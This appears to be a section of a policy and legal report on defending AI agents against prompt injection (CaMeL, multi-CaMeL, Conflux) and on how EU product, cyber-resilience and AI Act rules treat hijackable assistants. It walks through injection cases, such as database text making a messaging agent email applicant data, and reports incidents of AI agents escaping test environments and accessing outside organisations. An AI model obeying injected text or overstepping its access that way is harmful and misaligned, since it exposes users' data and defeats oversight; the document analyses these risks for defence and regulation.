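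Even when a plan is possible, the assistant fails more often with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks that involved several agents, and found that giving each agent CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, because it has to write a program, run it, and sometimes correct it and start again.

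Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it must prepare for whatever might appear there. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in an earlier test with simpler tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents. An attacker could also make the agent take the wrong branch. If the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, for example, a fake notice could lead the agent to the attacker's website. Similarly, if a user asks the assistant to forward complaints to the legal department and archive all other email, a sender may be able to get his complaint archived.

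#### A successor for several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each one. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data. It then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

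In October 2026 the same researchers proposed a successor, multi-CaMeL, which uses separate channels for instructions and data in messages between agents. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra channel lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

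Multi-CaMeL's score of zero is limited evidence that it works, because GPT-5.5 also scored zero without any protection, so the attacks in this test were not especially difficult. Its design is a stronger argument for it, because an attacker's text can't reach a planning model, however well written it is, provided that the interpreter has no bugs.

#### Where outside limits fall short

Simplified versions of CaMeL may not work as well as the full design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a reduced form that only checked commands before the agent ran them, along with another control system called Progent. Neither clearly lowered the success rate of attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Of the added defences tested, only Meta SecAlign measurably improved security, and Nasr and colleagues had defeated that trained model 96% of the time. *INFUSE*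 did not test the full CaMeL design, so the result doesn't refute it. But companies are likely to take shortcuts too, and checking a few commands before they run isn't equivalent to keeping the attacker's text away from the planner.

Limits can also be too loose. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits meant to contain the agent.

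*Conflux*, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, proposes a stricter rule, under which an action goes ahead only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take that action. This would stop a stranger from using the assistant to send out company files. Applied literally, it might also stop the assistant from answering a stranger's email, unless the company had given outsiders permission to trigger a reply. The paper proves that the rule holds if the system keeps a complete record of who influenced what, but its tests with agents covered only reading, so there is little evidence yet of how the rule would work in an office.

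### What a developer can promise

Training and classifiers reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but a determined attacker can raise it again by rewriting the text of the attack. Limits outside the model reduce what an attacker gains from each success, and rewriting the text doesn't change those limits.

If an attacker makes 15 attempts on each of 10,000 email assistants, and the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 applies, he can expect to hijack about 200. If each assistant can search its owner's whole mailbox and write to anyone, he may get the contents of 200 mailboxes, or 2,000 if he finds a better attack that raises the rate to 20%. If the software instead lets each assistant see only the conversation it is answering, and write only to the people already in it, he may still hijack just as many, but each can send him little that he hasn't already received. The owner, though, can no longer use the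 assistant to find answers in old correspondence.

A developer therefore can't honestly promise that nobody will hijack the assistant, but can promise a limit on the loss. For example, the developer might guarantee that the assistant will never send more than 20 messages an hour, will write to new addresses only after the user confirms on a separate screen, and will keep deleted mail for 30 days. A customer can test each of these promises without knowing anything about the model. Nannini and colleagues say that limits of this kind, enforced outside the model, are a particular challenge for companies whose agents must comply with EU law. Countries differ on whether a product without such limits is defective because a safer design was available.

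Some uses remain too risky even after developers limit the harm. An assistant that can pay invoices of up to €50 may be an acceptable risk, but one that can empty the company's account with a single payment probably isn't. David C advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

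## How does EU product-safety law turn a cyber weakness into a breach?

A company that sells an email assistant in the EU can break the law before anyone attacks the product. The General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products that could hurt people, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to the security of hardware and software whether or not anybody could get hurt. Both require the manufacturer to work out how an intruder could misuse the product and to take adequate measures, but neither requires the product to be impossible to hijack. Deciding what is adequate is hard when nobody knows how to remove the weakness.

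### Dangerous consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, counts protection against malicious third parties as part of safety. The manufacturer of a talking doll must therefore consider whether a stranger could use it to speak to a child. If the doll accepts a connection from any phone nearby, an authority can treat it as dangerous even if no stranger has tried this. The manufacturer must also consider functions that learn or change after the sale, such as an AI model that may behave differently next year.

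The Regulation leaves out purely commercial losses and products that only businesses are likely to use. It defines a product as an "item" that consumers use or are likely to use, and the definition doesn't mention software. A speaker with a built-in assistant is clearly an item, but it is unsettled whether software sold without a device, such as an app, is one. The definition includes items that a company supplies free of charge or as part of a service, which favours counting apps. However, the rules on packaging and batch numbers make little sense for a download, and EU legislators named software expressly when they wanted the CRA to cover it.

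If the CRA covers a product, the General Product Safety Regulation applies only to the safety risks that the CRA leaves out. Suppose a chatbot app tells a user to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when combined. If an attacker caused this with a hidden instruction on a web page, it is a security problem under the CRA. If the model made a mistake, the General Product Safety Regulation might apply, but only if an app counts as an "item" under that regulation.

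### What the CRA requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) responds to three problems: many products had vulnerabilities, manufacturers supplied too few security updates, and buyers couldn't tell which products were secure. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaches the essential security requirements can then be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze.

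The manufacturer must start with a risk assessment that considers the product's purpose, its foreseeable use and its users. People will obviously use an email assistant to read messages from strangers, so an assessment that considered only messages from colleagues would be incomplete. The manufacturer then applies the Act's security requirements based on those risks.

| Requirement | What it might mean for an email assistant |
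|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release | Closing a route like the one that carried data out in EchoLeak before selling the product |
| Secure settings by default | Asking the user before writing to a new address, unless the user turns this off |
| A small attack surface | Leaving out tools and file access that the assistant doesn't need |
| Limits on the damage from an incident | Capping the number of messages it can send in an hour |
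| Records of relevant activity | Logging each use of a tool |
| Security updates | Installing them automatically by default, while letting the user opt out |

After release, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates. It must give outsiders a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities, have a policy for handling their reports, and publish details of each flaw once a fix is available. It must also keep a list of the product's software components. In March 2026, a company with such a list could have quickly checked whether its product contained either of the altered versions of LiteLLM.

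Manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance on the Act, explains that repeating the same tests isn't enough, because new threats may require new tests. An AI developer that ran the same list of prompt injections every three months would probably not meet this requirement, since a fixed list misses attacks that adapt to a defence.

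A manufacturer must handle a product's vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The security consultancy Schutzwerk adds in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) that products with a longer expected life need longer support. A manufacturer can stop fixing an old version only if its users can move to the latest one without paying for it or for new equipment. These rules could be demanding for a company that builds an installed assistant on somebody else's model. If the supplier withdraws the model after two years, the company may have to rebuild the assistant on another model and test it again, perhaps more than once.

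Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties, but not from reporting, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose, however small the change in the code. Letting a read-only email assistant send email would probably count. Changing the developer's instructions might also count, since in Microsoft's email experiment a sensible-looking change of this kind made an attack much more likely to succeed. According to Orrick, the manufacturer of an older product doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance even after a substantial modification.

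Most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, but some riskier types of product need a stricter procedure. For high-risk AI systems, meeting the CRA's requirements can also help satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

### Which AI products does the CRA cover?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if a company supplies it in the course of business. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance to help companies decide whether this includes their products. The guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the announcement *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the CRA.

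A coding agent that a programmer downloads and runs on his own computer is clearly a product under the CRA. Its model, however, usually runs on a distant server. The Act treats such "remote data processing" as part of the product only if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had someone do so on its behalf. A developer that uses its own model in its agent must therefore secure the model's servers as part of the agent.

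If a start-up builds its agent on a model that another company offers to everyone, the model probably isn't part of the start-up's product. Schutzwerk concludes this about general-purpose cloud storage from an outside supplier, and the same reasoning seems to apply to models. The start-up must still assess the model as it would any other component, and the agent as a whole must be secure enough. The answer is less clear if the supplier adapts the model specially for the start-up, since the supplier might then be developing software on the start-up's behalf.

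A phone app that depends on its maker's servers is an easier case. The CRA's recitals give a nearly identical example, an app that needs access to its maker's database or software interface. The servers count as part of the product to the extent that the app needs them, but the company's personnel records don't. Advisers differ on the systems that distribute updates. Orrick says infrastructure for distributing security updates isn't part of the product, while Schutzwerk thinks a manufacturer's own update service probably is. An intruder who controls an update server may be able to send malicious code to every user, so a manufacturer would be unwise to leave the server out of the risk assessment. Whether or not the update system is part of the product, the Act requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely.

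On the Commission's reading, the CRA does not cover a chatbot that people use only in a browser. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the guidance covers software that users obtain and run themselves, but not software that runs remotely and that they only access. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because its passage on placing software on the market referred to both downloads and remote access.

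A separate EU directive on network security, NIS 2, applies to cloud services from medium-sized and large companies. It governs how those companies manage security but doesn't impose the CRA's rules on releasing a product. This leaves a considerable gap, since an attack like SearchLeak can affect someone who uses only a browser. If the company also offers the chatbot as an app, the CRA covers the servers that the app needs, even if browser users rely on the same servers.

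A free open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is the least settled of the five cases. The CRA defines software as computer code, which the draft guidance describes as instructions that a processor executes, directly or after translation. A file of weights contains only numbers, so it might not be software, though the program that runs it is.

If the model does count as software, whether the CRA applies depends partly on its licence and its maker's business. The CRA generally exempts free and open-source software unless someone makes money from it, but the source code must be public and the licence must let everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Some open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, and many come without their training code or data, so it is uncertain whether they qualify. A free download doesn't guarantee the exemption either. Orrick notes that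 free software can still legally be on the market if it helps its maker earn money from another product or service, as a model might for a company that sells hosting. Organisations that support free software without selling it may have lighter duties as "stewards", and don't face fines. Anyone who builds the model into a paid product has a manufacturer's duties for that product.

The Act plainly covers the talking toy, and its manufacturer must follow a stricter procedure for showing compliance because connected toys count as "important products". If the toy needs a phone app to work, the app is probably part of the same product, since the draft guidance treats a fitness band and its app that way. The manufacturer may need an outside body to assess the toy unless it follows suitable European standards, few of which exist yet. According to the European Commission's *First European standard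 published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles, with more than 30 others in preparation. By contrast, a browser chatbot faces no assessment under the Act, even if it can search a company's correspondence.

### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

One part of the CRA already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting product security. The duty covers products they have already sold and continues after the support period ends.

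The European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a shared online platform, filing each report only once. The report goes to a national cybersecurity response team and, except in special circumstances, simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the full notification.

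A manufacturer becomes "aware" when, after an initial assessment, it is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. It must examine suspicious signs without delay, so it can't postpone the deadline by ignoring them.

Suppose a researcher tells a manufacturer on Monday 2 November 2026 about a flaw like EchoLeak in its installed email assistant. The manufacturer searches its logs and finishes its initial assessment at 3 pm on Tuesday, and its duties depend on what it finds.

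| | Only the researcher used the flaw | A criminal also used it |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs show | Test messages between the researcher's own accounts | Customers' files going to an unknown server |
| Early warning | Not required | By 3 pm on Wednesday 4 November |
| Full notification | Not required | By 3 pm on Friday 6 November |
| Final report, if a fix is ready on 16 November | Not required | By 30 November |
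| Informing users | Required once a fix is available, when the full duties apply | Required after the manufacturer becomes aware, including any steps that users can take |

Publishing the attack would not change the first outcome. Schutzwerk reports that BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said at a September 2026 webinar that a published exploit doesn't make a vulnerability "actively exploited" if nobody has observed its use. The manufacturer could still report the flaw voluntarily. The CRA's recitals also exclude flaws found through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting, so a researcher doesn't trigger the deadline just by proving that an attack works.

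The real EchoLeak would have belonged in the first column, assuming the CRA covered Copilot and Microsoft was right that no customers were affected. The current reporting duty would not have required Microsoft to tell an authority during the months it spent fixing the flaw.

The distinction between the two columns depends heavily on the logs, which can look normal after an attack. If the customer holds the logs, the manufacturer may never see them. A small number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that criminals rarely use such attacks.

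A company must report an exploited flaw in a supplier's component only if its own product contains the vulnerable code, an attacker can reach that code in the product, and someone is exploiting it there. If criminals hijack one company's email assistant, another company that uses the same model doesn't automatically have to report anything, but it has good reason to check whether the attack also works on its own product.

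### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

Once the full duties apply, a manufacturer may not release a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. Read literally, this rule might prohibit every email assistant built on a language model, because developers know about prompt injection and attackers can still sometimes use it against even the most resistant models.

The rule probably doesn't go that far. The Act also requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and Orrick reports that the guidance accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate risk entirely. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, says that exploitability depends on the individual case, including existing protections. A manufacturer could therefore argue that prompt injection isn't exploitable in its product if a hijacked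 assistant can only write a bad summary, but it would struggle to argue this if the assistant can search a whole mailbox and write to anyone.

A sensible interpretation would apply the release rule to a specific way of attacking a specific product. The image route in EchoLeak was a vulnerability of this kind, and Microsoft could close it. The manufacturer would then address the model's general tendency to follow instructions in outside text in its risk assessment. But this distinction is hard to maintain for prompt injection. If a tester shows a manufacturer an email that hijacks its assistant one time in 50, that email is a specific attack. The manufacturer can train the model to resist it, but another attacker can reword the email.

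A manufacturer remains responsible for a weakness that has no complete fix. According to Orrick, if available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the email assistant, this might mean letting it reply only to people already in a conversation, or blocking its access to old correspondence. The guidance doesn't allow a manufacturer to reject such limits merely because they would hurt sales.

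A warning to the customer won't usually be enough either. Schutzwerk explains that if a control system's manual says to use it only on trusted networks, that doesn't replace a proper check on who is giving the commands. Similarly, it would hardly be enough for the manufacturer of an email assistant to tell customers not to let it read email from strangers.

A developer might argue that a language model, by its nature, can't completely separate instructions from data. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowance for requirements that don't suit a product's nature. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer would have to document the problem and reduce the risk in other ways, so the product would probably still need limits outside the model.

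#### How long can a fix wait?

The guidance is more helpful on flaws that a manufacturer knows how to fix. *Product Risks Today* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, explains that the manufacturer may weigh the danger of leaving a known exploitable vulnerability in place against a good reason for briefly delaying the fix. The danger depends on how severe the flaw is, how easily it could be exploited and how much harm could result. A good reason might be that a slightly later release would fix several flaws at once, or that an immediate repair would unnecessarily take a critical system offline. Cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own.

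The forged click in Claude for Chrome shows how this might work, although the CRA's full duties didn't apply in 2026. Manifold rated the flaw as severe and said the repair needed only one line of code. On those facts, Anthropic would have little reason to wait. It could answer that it was preparing a complete fix for a wider problem, which is close to a reason the guidance accepts. But Manifold reported the flaw in May and it was still there in July, so an authority would have to decide whether that delay was short.

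The release rule also applies only when a product first goes on the market. Under the guidance, a company that offers a new program for download is treated as having released all copies of that version at once. Suppose it does so on 1 January 2028, a researcher finds a serious flaw on the 10th, and a customer downloads the program on the 15th. The customer gets a product with a known flaw, but the company hasn't broken the release rule. It must instead meet its separate duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay. (If it fails to supply a fix, this may also matter when a victim claims compensation.)

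The Commission's reading is more lenient than the statute, which forbids known exploitable vulnerabilities at release and doesn't mention a short delay. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had raised concerns about the draft guidance but welcomed the final version for giving manufacturers more flexibility in managing vulnerabilities. Because the guidance isn't binding, a court could still take a stricter view.

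### Can manufacturers keep up with AI that finds flaws?

AI tools can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, which may make the CRA's process unworkable. Noze points to 432 CVE entries in two days for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The immediate danger is smaller than that number might imply, because the kernel's maintainers give CVE numbers to many bugs that attackers may never exploit. But each company that uses the kernel still has to find out which of them matter to its product.

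The release rule makes this problem worse because only known flaws count against a manufacturer. A company that searches its product thoroughly with AI may have a long list of known flaws on the day of release, while a careless competitor has a short one. If the careful company had to fix every flaw on its list before release, it might never sell the product, and it would have been better off not searching.

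The Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July 2026, and ENISA issued two papers on handling vulnerabilities the same month. Freshfields finds no new legal duties in them, but says they raise expectations of how manufacturers should respond. ENISA accepts that AI increases the number of vulnerabilities that arise at the same time, and says manufacturers should decide which to deal with first and be able to justify the decision.

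ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook*, which is mainly for smaller manufacturers, sets out four options for each flaw: fix it now, reduce the risk another way, accept it for a defined period, or postpone the repair with a written reason. For each decision, the manufacturer should record its reasoning, name someone responsible and set a review date. In its paper on advanced AI, ENISA also recommends two existing tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a supplier state whether a flaw in a component affects its product.

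This answers much of the objection for ordinary software. A manufacturer that receives 400 new entries can use VEX statements to set aside those that don't affect its product, then start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use. It also doesn't have to report every discovery, only exploited flaws and severe incidents. But the number of reports will rise if AI also helps criminals attack more products.

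The tools are less useful for prompt injection. EPSS uses data about past attacks to score flaws that have CVE numbers, but many injections have no CVE number, and researchers have recorded few criminal uses of them. A low or missing score might only reflect a lack of data. A developer would learn more by checking what a hijacked assistant could do with its tools.

Setting priorities also takes time, which a small company may not have. Attackers can use AI to turn a flaw into a working attack quickly, so a reasonable decision to delay a repair for a month may look wrong after a week. A company could shorten its list of known flaws by looking for fewer. That would conflict with its duty to test regularly, though an authority may find poor testing harder to prove than a failure to repair a known flaw.

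## What does the EU AI Act add for high-risk systems and the largest models?

A chatbot that people use only in a browser probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), but the AI Act applies however people access a system. The AI Act's cybersecurity rules cover only two groups of developers, which it calls providers. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them resistant to outsiders who try to change how they work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, called models with systemic risk, must protect the models and the computers that hold them. An email assistant is usually not a high-risk system, but the model it uses may well be one with systemic risk.

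### Why most assistants aren't high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education and the administration of justice.

Two agents with almost the same design can therefore fall into different classes. In their survey of common uses, Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. An agent that gives customers refunds is high-risk only if it takes part in credit or insurance decisions, and one that pays invoices only if it judges creditworthiness. The class depends largely on whose rights the system affects, so an agent that could empty a company's bank account may fall outside the high-risk rules even if a stranger could easily hijack it.

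The July 2026 amendments narrowed the product route. Under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Features for convenience or user assistance don't count. The chatbot in a talking doll is therefore probably not a safety component, even though a stranger who hijacked it could speak to a child. The CRA would still apply to the doll.

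General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything, including shortlisting job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, such a chatbot is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its assistant to recruiters probably couldn't rely on a clause forbidding them to assess candidates with it.

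### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

The recruiter's tool that scores CVs is a high-risk system, and a candidate can attack it by hiding an instruction in a CV. Article 15 of the Act requires such a system to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the provider doesn't have to guarantee that every attack will fail.

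The candidate is clearly trying to alter the output, and the company didn't invite him to choose his own score. He might argue that he isn't "unauthorised" because it invited him to send a CV, but that reading would exclude many attacks on AI, which often arrive through a channel that is open to everyone.

Article 15 also lists attacks that the provider must address where appropriate, but it doesn't mention prompt injection. The definitions below come from *prEN 18282*, a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have written to support Article 15.

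| Attack listed in Article 15 | Definition in the draft standard | Does it cover the hidden line in the CV? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system uses or retrieves while running | Not on the Act's wording, which mentions only training data; possibly on the draft's |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with the model, its training or its ready-made components | No, because the model stays the same |
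| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A small change to an input that causes very different behaviour, or any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs | Probably |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting sensitive information, for instance about training data, the model's numbers or its hidden instructions | No, because the candidate wants a better score, not information |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in a model's design or configuration, including too few limits on its behaviour | Arguably, since the model can't reliably separate instructions from data |

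Tool hijacking fits the list less well. In the WhatsApp attack, a malicious connector's description led an assistant to send a user's messages to a stranger. The description was an input that caused the model to make a mistake, so it may count as model evasion. But the damage also depended on the assistant's access to a second, genuine connector, and nothing on the list concerns what an agent is allowed to do with its tools.

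Gardhouse and colleagues make this criticism more generally. They argue that the list suits agents poorly because it concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, whereas an attacker may get an agent to combine several steps that each look harmless. In their example, a hijacked agent advises people on money or health. Each answer seems helpful, but over many conversations the agent steers the user's decisions by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. A test that examines one answer at a time could easily miss this.

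The reply is that the list doesn't limit the general duty. Hijacking an agent changes its use and outputs, whatever the attack is called, and the Act requires the provider's measures to "include" protection against the listed attacks, which leaves room for others. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation. The reply seems right about what the law covers, but it doesn't answer the concern about what providers will do. A provider that works through the list might test its model thoroughly without ever considering whether the CV tool needs permission to send email.

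Other articles partly fill the gap. The provider of a high-risk system must assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also tell customers what level of cybersecurity to expect and which known conditions could affect it. A recruiter who buys the CV tool should therefore learn that hidden text can change a score.

### The unfinished standard

A European standard can make Article 15 easier to apply. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft of prEN 18282 defines direct and indirect prompt injection, so a provider that follows it can't overlook them. But the draft has several pages on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack listed in Article 15, and only about a page on threats specific to generative AI.

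According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This suits prompt injection, which has no complete fix. The provider of the CV tool could remove hidden text from CVs, keep the tool from sending email, and have a recruiter read some of the rejected applications. The weakness is that the provider writes the justification, and an authority may not read it until something has gone wrong.

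The draft does not cover ordinary security flaws. A provider could follow it carefully and still leave a database open to the internet, so providers will also need conventional security standards.

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. In Germany, the comment period ended on 15 July, according to the national standards body (DIN, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the response to the draft was positive. Comments on the draft would then be addressed only in the next version. This could matter for agents, because Nannini and colleagues found that recent research on attacks against them came too late for the working drafts of January 2026. Unless the drafters have since added this research, the first published version may be weakest on agents.

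Only one standard for the AI Act had appeared in the Official Journal by October 2026, Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work.

### Using the CRA to satisfy Article 15

Some high-risk systems are also products under the CRA. Under Article 12 of the CRA, such a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the CRA's essential security requirements, its manufacturer has suitable processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer shows in the declaration of conformity that the system reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires.

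Under this last condition, a manufacturer relying on the CRA must consider poisoned data and misleading inputs, which the CRA's recitals mention for such products, as well as show that its CV tool installs updates and encrypts files. It must still meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. If the CV tool runs only in a browser and so falls outside the CRA, its provider must show directly that the tool complies with Article 15.

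### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. EU legislators' reasons included the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

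Article 15 will therefore start to apply to the CV tool nine days before the CRA's main duties. Until then, a provider that fails to protect the tool against hidden instructions in CVs doesn't breach Article 15, though other laws may apply. A system already on the market before the rules apply to it generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to release early. Once the rules apply, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

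### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system somebody else built becomes the system's provider. A recruitment agency that sells the CV tool under its own brand therefore takes on the provider's legal duties, although it can agree with the original developer on who does the work.

It also happens if a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Letting the CV tool send rejections automatically might qualify, because a hidden instruction could then do more damage. Substantial modification is harder to judge for agents, since their behaviour can drift as they store memories and adapt to results. An attacker can cause this drift deliberately by inserting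 notes into an agent's memory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

Firms can easily overlook that changing an AI system's purpose may make it high-risk. For example, a small firm that sets up its general email assistant to rank incoming job applications may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to make it resist hidden instructions. It is less clear whether the same would follow if a manager asked the assistant about two candidates once.

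The firm will need help to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. That statement helps to keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class, but it can also leave the small firm without help. The firm's safest choice, though, would be not to use the assistant for this purpose.

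### Protecting the largest models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, with theft of the weights as the main concern.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It is voluntary, and providers that don't sign can comply in another way, but those that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Under the Code, providers decide which attackers they need to withstand and choose their protections accordingly, including encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the model. Providers must also guard against employees who misuse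 their access and against a model that copies itself out of the company's control.

Outsiders must test these protections, and simulated attacks should show whether staff notice an intruder. If someone steals the weights, the Code requires the provider to send a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five days of learning of the theft. The CRA requires a first warning within 24 hours. The Code also requires the provider to make particular people responsible for managing these risks, a requirement that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines in detail.

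The duty to protect the weights ends when the provider securely deletes them or publishes them, as with an open-weight model.

None of this gives much protection to the owner of a hijacked email assistant, because the attacker steals the owner's mail, not the model's weights. Providers must also assess systemic risks, but a leaked mailbox is not among the four that the Code always requires them to consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Prompt injection becomes an Article 55 problem when the hijacked agent is used inside an AI company. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such an agent could act as a trusted insider and give an attacker access to the company's models.

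Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse, but the AI Office has to judge their own methods instead of checking them against the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Office could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15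 million, whichever is higher.

The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, they concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI systems did the attacking in these incidents, so they are weak evidence of how the Office would treat a product that an outsider had hijacked, though its questions also covered the companies' security.

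*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, so a company whose unreleased model caused harm during testing could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. By late November the Commission was still gathering information, and campaigners and researchers had written to EU leaders asking for the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, because the most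 demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

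## Who pays under EU law when an intruder exploits a defective product?

An authority can fine a company that breaches the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) or the AI Act, but the people an intruder has harmed don't receive that money and have to claim compensation separately. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), lets some of them claim from the manufacturer even if the manufacturer was careful. They can claim for injuries and lost family photographs, but not for stolen money or leaked secrets.

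### What changes on 9 December 2026

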